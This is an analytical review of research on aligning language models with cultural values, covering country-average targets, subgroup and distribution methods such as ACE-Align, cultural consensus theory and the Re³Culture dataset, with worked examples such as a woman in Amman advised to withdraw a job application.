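In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), three commercial models gave advice on ten personal dilemmas to users from ten countries. The advice became more collectivist when users said where they were from. Jeripity Venkata also reports that the models were more individualist than local survey averages everywhere except Japan. That comparison is doubtful because the question numbers in the study don't match the World Values Survey's. For example, the study uses question 75 for gender roles, but in that wave of the survey, question 75 is about confidence in universities. The models also tended to recommend caution when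 a user wanted to challenge a manager, a result that doesn't depend on the survey. Their default advice may therefore be less uniformly individualist than critics of Western bias assume.

### Between stereotyping and erasure

Developers risk stereotyping people if they use nationality and treating everyone as American if they ignore it. *ACE-Align* (2026) classifies these errors as "stereotyping" and "erasure". *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses Hofstede's scores, also recognises both risks. It warns of "algorithmic cultural imperialism" if Western values become the default everywhere, but concedes that national scores are averages that miss the diversity within a country.

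Research on fairness has a similar problem. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring differences between groups. But these differences can matter. For example, an American shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models decide whether a group difference should matter before answering the question. This gave the best results in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. A chatbot could likewise decide whether nationality should matter before it answers, which would at least keep it from bringing up power distance in response to unrelated requests, such as help with a spreadsheet.

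The dilemma is sharpest for people who disagree with those around them. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) presented models with situations in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one, a user who values honesty asks whether to correct a coworker publicly in a place where people favour indirect feedback. The models followed custom more often in Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western ones. They also made the least allowance for personal preference when both people in the situation came from the same country. The models could therefore give a foreigner more freedom to break a Malaysian custom than they give a Malaysian who objects to it.

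Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about such situations. Participants agreed least when they judged situations in their own country. This may partly reflect ignorance of other countries, since people tend to see outsiders in simpler terms. But it also means the people who know a custom best may be the least certain that everyone should follow it. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.24 at best.

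### Whether thick description can be scaled

Schmer-Galunder wants AI developers to learn from anthropology but calls fieldwork an "impractical" way to do it, because it takes one to three years. Sending one anthropologist to each of the 102 countries The Culture Factor counts would take 102 to 306 person-years, and each anthropologist would get to know only one community.

Scoring is also difficult if alignment exists only in individual interactions, because a developer can't then use a general benchmark to check whether the new version of a model is better than the old one. But the developer could take a sample of real conversations, ask people who know the setting whether each answer suited it, and count how many did. Orlowski and colleagues recommend something similar, including feedback from culturally diverse users and ethnographic study of how people use the systems.

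*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, shows how meaning can be lost when descriptions of a culture are turned into numbers. It used answers from people in nine countries to an open question about which artefacts, practices or other attributes mattered most in their own culture. To compare the answers with models' descriptions of each country, the researchers had Gemini sort them into 11 categories, then calculated percentages by country. One Japanese respondent listed shrines, temples, the Obon festival and visits to graves. The answer was reduced to architecture, events, customs and values, without what visiting a grave means to this person.

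On average, values, norms, beliefs and morality made up about 7% of the labels. This suggests that a system aligned only on value dimensions would miss most of what people mention when they describe their culture. The low share doesn't show that values are unimportant, because the question's wording encouraged people to give concrete examples.

The cost of fieldwork is a good reason not to replace every survey with thick description, but it doesn't justify basing advice on a country score. A chatbot can ask the engineer how this manager usually takes correction, and the engineer can answer in one sentence.

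### From an average to advice

As the case of the school counsellor showed, even an accurate average can't justify advice by itself. An AI system that bases advice on an average must also assume that the majority's opinion is a good reason for this user to follow it.

The premise is nearly true for some customs. In one of Arif and colleagues' situations, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and it is polite to open it later. Opening it immediately is rude because people there consider it rude, so their expectation creates the reason to wait. Beliefs about what people are entitled to don't create reasons in this way. Women's claim to jobs doesn't become weaker than men's because most people in a country think it is.

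Local expectations are relevant to the engineer's question because custom largely determines whether to raise the error in the meeting or in private. But the decision to correct the figure at all should depend on the harm it could do, which is unrelated to power distance.

### A user in Jordan who disagrees

In the World Values Survey (2023), 980 of 1,203 people interviewed in Jordan in 2018 (81%) agreed that men have a stronger claim than women to scarce jobs, and 147 (12%) disagreed. In the American sample (World Values Survey, 2024), 5% agreed and 79% disagreed. These are shares of the people interviewed, not estimates for the whole population.

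Suppose a woman in Amman has applied for an engineering job. Her uncle tells her to withdraw because her male cousin has applied too and jobs are scarce. She thinks this is unfair and asks a chatbot what to do.

On a scale where 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly", the average Jordanian answer is 1.7, so a chatbot that followed it would advise her to withdraw. Matching the whole range of answers wouldn't solve the problem, because a chatbot that gave each opinion as often as Jordanians do would have about a 12% chance of telling her to keep her application, regardless of her own view.

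There are serious arguments for representing the norm, but they don't justify telling her to withdraw. The chatbot's developer may be a foreign company with no authority to correct what four in five respondents believe, and if it imposes its own view on users everywhere, it does what critics of the Western default complain about. That is a reason for modesty, but telling her to withdraw isn't modest, because it takes her uncle's side. Advice that ignores the norm could also harm her, for example by leaving her unprepared for a break with her family. The chatbot can warn her about the consequences without endorsing the norm.

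The argument for refusing is that she has an equal claim to the job. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compares survey answers with human rights standards and finds that people in countries including Jordan, Kenya and Pakistan were more likely to give answers that it counts as violations. "Violations" is too strong a word, because holding an opinion doesn't violate anyone's rights, but an employer or an AI system that acted on this opinion could. The objection can also come from outside the West. Mwesigwa cites the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who considered impartial concern for others a human universal.

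Refusal has drawbacks too, since a chatbot that won't discuss the norm can't help her answer her uncle. Someone must also decide which norms to refuse, and training may determine that by accident. For example, PLURAL's national models barely moved on gender egalitarianism, possibly because of earlier safety training.

The chatbot could instead describe the norm without adopting it. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish descriptive questions, about how the world is, from normative ones, about how it should be. The chatbot could tell her that many people around her will probably side with her uncle, that some will not, and that she is entitled to keep her application. It could then help her plan the conversation. She would get the useful information from the survey without the majority deciding for her. This approach isn't neutral, because it treats the decision as hers, but the alternatives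 aren't neutral either.

Describing a norm accurately takes more than one survey question. In a 22-nation survey, the Pew Research Center found that solid majorities in the predominantly Muslim countries, and in India, China, South Korea and Nigeria, thought women should be able to work outside the home. Most people there also favoured men when jobs were scarce. A chatbot that mentioned only the second result would make these societies sound more hostile to women's careers than they are. A majority can also be very small. According to Axios' *Global poll* (2020), 52% of South Koreans favoured men in a job shortage, compared with 79% of Indians, so "South Koreans believe men should come first when jobs are scarce" would be a poor summary.

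Models also accept false descriptions too easily. If the uncle's message claimed that no respectable Jordanian woman would compete with a man for work, and she pasted it into the chat, the model might repeat the claim as fact. When Arif and colleagues stated the opposite of a country's real custom in the prompt, the share of answers with the expected advice fell to between 16% and 43%, even though the models often had the correct information. Training on such false statements raised the share to between 85% and 93%.

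Some systems can't leave the decision to the user. If the employer in Amman uses a model to rank applicants, the model must place her above or below her cousin. A note about the norm beside the ranking wouldn't help her if the model had already ranked her lower because of her sex.

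## From 2026: targets built from subgroups, distributions and concrete situations

Several projects published in 2026 use more detailed targets than country averages. Some try to match the full spread of a country's answers or the views of groups within it, and one asks people what they would do in particular situations.

### Two countries with the same average

Suppose a survey asks how often a junior employee should correct a manager in a meeting, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). In one country, half the people answer 1 and half answer 5. In another, everyone answers 3. Both countries average 3, so a model that always answered 3 would match both averages, even though nobody in the first country gave that answer.

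Researchers often use the Wasserstein distance to compare whole distributions. It is the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. To turn "everyone at 3" into the divided country, half of the answers move down two steps and half move up two, so the distance is 2. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4. *ACE-Align* converts this distance into a score out of 100, which here would be 100 × (1 − 2/4) = 50. The table applies the same formula to four imaginary models.

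| Model's answers | Model's average | Score against the divided country | Score against the united country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 50 | 100 |
| Half 1, half 5 | 3 | 100 | 50 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 to 5 equally often | 3 | 80 | 70 |

The last row shows that random answers can score 70 or 80, so a score in that range isn't impressive.

A chatbot can match the whole range of answers and still give bad advice, as with the woman in Amman. In the divided country, it would do better to tell the engineer that people disagree sharply about this and that the manager could be on either side. A chatbot working only from the average might recommend a compromise that both sides dislike.

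A model can come fairly close to each country's most common answers and still make the countries too alike. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer World Values Survey questions as people from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. They measured how close each answer was to the country's most common one, and how far apart the five sets of answers were. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.12), though with only 18 models the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. The model with the most varied answers scored 36.12 for diversity, compared with 44.07 for the real countries. But the human figure also uses one answer per country, so if a country split 51 to 49, the figure would leave out the 49%.

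### ACE-Align: how answers shift between groups

In a divided country, it would help to know which groups hold which view. ACE-Align (January 2026) trains a model on how answers differ between groups. Luo and colleagues describe people by country and up to four two-valued attributes: gender, education (college or not), residence (urban or rural) and marital status. They compare groups that differ in only one attribute, such as married, college-educated Indian women in cities and in villages. The model answers as a member of each group, and training brings the difference between its two answers closer to the difference between the groups in the World Values Survey.

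Suppose 40% of urban women and 50% of rural women agree with a statement, a difference of 10 points. Luo and colleagues call it stereotyping if the model's answers for the two groups differ by 25 points, exaggerating the effect of living in a rural area, and erasure if they differ by only 2 points, understating it. A difference in the opposite direction is a third kind of error.

A model could predict the shift correctly but get the percentages themselves wrong, for example by predicting 70% and 80%. Luo and colleagues therefore trained the model first on each group's most common answer, as an anchor, and then on the shifts. They tested it on a different survey, the International Social Survey Programme, for 11 of the 14 countries. For Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, which that survey did not cover, they used World Values Survey data held back from training. The table shows average scores for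 Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | One attribute in the prompt | Four attributes in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.25 | 80.60 |
| Most common answers only | 80.30 | 79.33 |
| Shifts only | 82.68 | 82.36 |
| Both (ACE-Align) | 85.87 | 85.42 |
| SimLLM, an earlier method | 84.49 | 83.79 |

Training this model only on the most common answers made it worse than not training it at all, probably because it pushed the model to give everyone in a group the same answer. ACE-Align did best on average, but its lead over SimLLM was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. ACE-Align also narrowed the score gap between richer and developing countries, from 3.40 points to 1.11 on the World Values Survey and from 2.53 to 0.85 on the other survey.

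The survey data also show that how much an attribute matters varies by country. On economic questions, answers differed most by gender in Australia and by urban or rural residence in India. A developer who finds that Australian men and women disagree about the economy could therefore be wrong to assume that Indian men and women do too.

More attributes would make the groups more specific but also smaller. Four attributes with two values each give 16 groups per country. In Chile, where the data cover 1,000 people, that leaves about 62 people per group, and three more attributes would leave about eight. Luo and colleagues drop comparisons in which either group has fewer than ten people, but ten is still very few. If half the people in each population agree with a statement, the difference in agreement between two random samples of ten has a standard error of √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) = 0.22, or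 22 percentage points. The model could easily learn a difference between urban and rural women that exists only in the sample.

### Testing whether a group shares one set of answers

ACE-Align chooses the groups in advance. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists introduced in 1986, instead uses people's answers to test whether they share a single view. *Carefully Considering Culture*, by Krishna Pothugunta and John Lalor, applies it to language models. The method needs individual answers, so they leave out Hofstede's country scores. It works as follows:

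1. Correlate each person's answers with everyone else's.
2. Find the first factor, the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible.
3. Give each person a "competence" score for how closely they follow that pattern.
4. Estimate the shared answers by averaging everyone's answers, with more weight for people with higher competence.

Researchers commonly look for a first factor at least three times as large as the second. According to *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews*, a lower ratio suggests that the group has more than one "correct" set of answers. *Cultural consensus and intracultural diversity in ethnotaxonomy*, a study of how people in a Brazilian fishing community classify fish, also required every person's score on the first factor to be positive.

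The second check matters when a group splits into opposite camps. Suppose two people answer four questions 1, 5, 1, 5, and two others answer 5, 1, 5, 1. The answers correlate perfectly within each pair and perfectly negatively between the pairs. One factor accounts for all of this, just as it would if all four people agreed, except that one pair has positive scores and the other negative. The formula that Pothugunta and Lalor published ignores the signs, so it would rate all four people as fully competent and estimate the shared answer to every question as 3, which nobody gave. Real populations rarely split so neatly, but the formula could still hide divisions it is meant to detect.

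Pothugunta and Lalor compared the consensus among models with the consensus among real people in ten countries, using 146 questions from the World Values Survey. For each country, they gave ten models six differently worded prompts and treated the 60 sets of answers as 60 respondents. In the table, agreement is the share of variance that the first factor explains, and a positive difference means that the models agreed with one another more than people did.

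| Topic | Countries | Consensus answers that matched | Models' agreement minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | Ethnically diverse | 100% | +0.17 |
| Corruption | Ethnically diverse | 80% | +0.23 |
| Science and technology | Ethnically diverse | 36% | +0.20 |
| Happiness and wellbeing | Less diverse | 36% | −0.31 |

On religion and corruption, the models mostly found the right answers but exaggerated how widely people shared them. On science and technology, they agreed on answers that often differed from people's. On wellbeing, they agreed less than people did. But the wellbeing questions include how often a family has gone without food, so people's agreement may reflect their incomes more than a shared culture.

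The prompts partly caused the exaggerated agreement, because they mostly asked how "someone from" a country would answer. If a model sensibly gives the most typical answer each time, its answers will vary less than a population's. Asking what percentage of people would choose each option would be a fairer test of whether a model captures disagreement within a population.

The comparison between countries also treats ethnic groups as separate cultures before anyone has compared their answers, an assumption that critics of essentialism reject. Pothugunta and Lalor call a country "single-culture" or "multi-culture" according to the probability that two random residents belong to different ethnic groups, which is 1% in Japan and 59% in Malaysia. The gap between the models' agreement and people's differed significantly between the two sets of countries only on wellbeing. The method also measures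 only the strength of a single consensus. An extension in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) can find several incompatible consensuses and would suit a divided country better.

The word "competence" is a problem too. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a higher score means closer agreement with the majority, not better cultural knowledge. Someone in a fishing village who gives a fish a different name from the one most people use may know less about fish, but a Jordanian woman who thinks she has an equal claim to a job doesn't know less about Jordan than neighbours who disagree. A developer who gave "competent" respondents more weight in an alignment target would still give dissenters less.

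### Re³Culture: what people do with their values

A distribution of survey answers may still be of little help in predicting what people do in a particular situation. Researchers can check this with Re³Culture, a dataset that Jing Yao and colleagues released in October 2026 and describe in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* The abstract gives the number of participants as more than 700, while the data tables list 924: 342 in Singapore, 210 in China, and 186 each in Japan and South Korea.

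Each participant completed VSM 2013 and a 21-question survey of Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. They then chose topics, such as family or work, and wrote principles for how people in their culture should behave. Finally, they picked concrete questions, ranked the values that mattered for each one and wrote an answer. They did all this twice, once giving their own views and once giving what they thought their community expected.

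The two points of view can differ considerably. One Singaporean participant considered whether a person should stay in the background. They ranked modesty and restraint first from the community's point of view, but rewarding competence and achievement first from their own, and wrote that nobody should ever be forced to stay in the background. A survey with questions only about "your culture" would have missed this disagreement.

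Yao and colleagues first compared groups on the Schwartz survey. Demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 points on average, nearly as much as the four cultures differed from one another (0.354). This is evidence against treating a culture as uniform, as are the older surveys that found most variation within countries. The comparison probably overstates the differences within cultures, because averages for small groups are less precise. The four cultures are also all Asian, so adding Sweden or Brazil might have increased the differences between cultures.

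They then tested whether people's survey answers predicted their priorities in concrete cases. For example, they checked whether someone who rated tradition above achievement in the survey also ranked it higher when both values were relevant to a case. The survey put such pairs in the right order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on another participant's survey answers were less accurate when that participant's values were less similar to the person's own, so the survey contains some information, but very little.

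Some of the weakness may come from the measurement. Participants ranked only about three values per case, and a language model assigned each value to one of Schwartz's ten categories. But priorities also changed with the topic. On law and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). On personal life choices, they gave conformity less weight than self-direction (0.115 against 0.361). A single conformity score would be misleading on at least one of these topics.

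When Yao and colleagues told large general-purpose models to answer as members of a culture, the models came closer to the participants' Hofstede results, but their priorities in concrete cases did not consistently come closer to people's. A developer who checked only the Hofstede scores could therefore conclude that the prompt worked when users would notice no improvement. In nearly every culture, the simulated answers were also closer to what participants thought their community valued than to participants' own values, which suggests that the models learned how a culture is perceived better than what its members think.

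Re³Culture also records reasons, which a choice between two answers leaves out. Yao and colleagues examined feedback from an earlier dataset, PRISM, in which people explained why they preferred some chatbot answers over others. Even in conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Preference tuning on such choices would mostly teach a model to be helpful.

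People can also give the same answer for different reasons. Two Singaporeans both said that neighbours shouldn't pressure anyone to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. One prioritised educating people with facts and using resources responsibly, the other people's freedom to choose. In the engineer's office, two colleagues might both recommend correcting the manager in private, one to protect the manager's dignity and the other because that is the proper channel. If the manager ignored the correction, the first colleague might let the matter drop, while the second might report it to someone more senior. A chatbot that had learned only their shared advice could not predict when their responses would differ.

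### Essentialism at a finer scale

These projects largely avoid claiming that all members of a culture agree, but they do less to address how a culture's boundaries are drawn. Yao and colleagues looked for consistent evidence that each participant belonged to a culture, including nationality, ethnicity, language, family background and length of residence. This approach is sensible if the aim is to describe Japan, but it makes people with mixed backgrounds, Abu-Lughod's "halfies", less likely to take part. The questionnaire also asked participants which one culture they identified with most.

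The choice of cases may exaggerate differences between cultures. The researchers kept a question only if language models playing members of different cultures answered it differently. Participants could then use it only if they rated it at least 4 out of 5 for cultural distinctiveness. Everyday decisions that people in Seoul and Singapore would make the same way therefore had little chance of entering the dataset. Hofstede had also favoured questions that separated countries.

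Language models also influenced how participants could describe their reasons. The researchers built a list of 396 values from answers that models gave while role-playing members of 22 cultures, and participants saw a short selection for each question. Participants could add their own values, but people often choose from the options they are shown. If the models' answers stereotyped what Koreans care about, some of those stereotypes could appear in the data as Koreans' own values.

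Smaller categories can also be used to essentialize people. ACE-Align's prompt describes, for example, an unmarried woman without a college education who lives in the countryside, and instructs the model to make sure its choice reflects that description. Such a woman may resent being assumed to think like other rural women as much as being assumed to think like other Indians. The ecological fallacy also remains, because a subgroup's average is still not the opinion of any one person in it. Luo and colleagues warn that their method could reinforce stereotypes, and say that their survey comparisons do not establish what causes people's views.

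Detailed targets also cost more. Including recruitment and management, Yao and colleagues paid about $15 per participant-hour in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. If each of the 924 participants had worked for ten hours, the total would have been about $216,000. At the same average per country, covering the 102 countries for which The Culture Factor reports scores would cost about $5.5 million. A university team could hardly afford that, but a leading AI company could, and it could collect new data every few years instead of relying on answers from 1970.

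Collecting detailed data about participants creates a privacy risk that more funding would not easily remove. Re³Culture replaces names with codes but records age group, occupation, marital status, religion, ethnicity, and cities of birth and residence. A few of these details together could identify someone from a small minority, and the dataset would then reveal where that person disagrees with their community. Leaving out the details would protect participants, but researchers could not then check whether the data represent minorities.

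Users face a similar trade-off. A chatbot can look up a power distance score from a country's name alone, but using a subgroup's views requires much more information, or guesswork, about the user. A divorced woman in a small town would have to reveal her divorce before the chatbot could place her in the right group, and it would then have the views of other divorced women. If she is willing to reveal that, she can also tell the chatbot what she wants. Yao and colleagues accept that information about a community should serve only as a revisable starting point and never override the values a user expresses.
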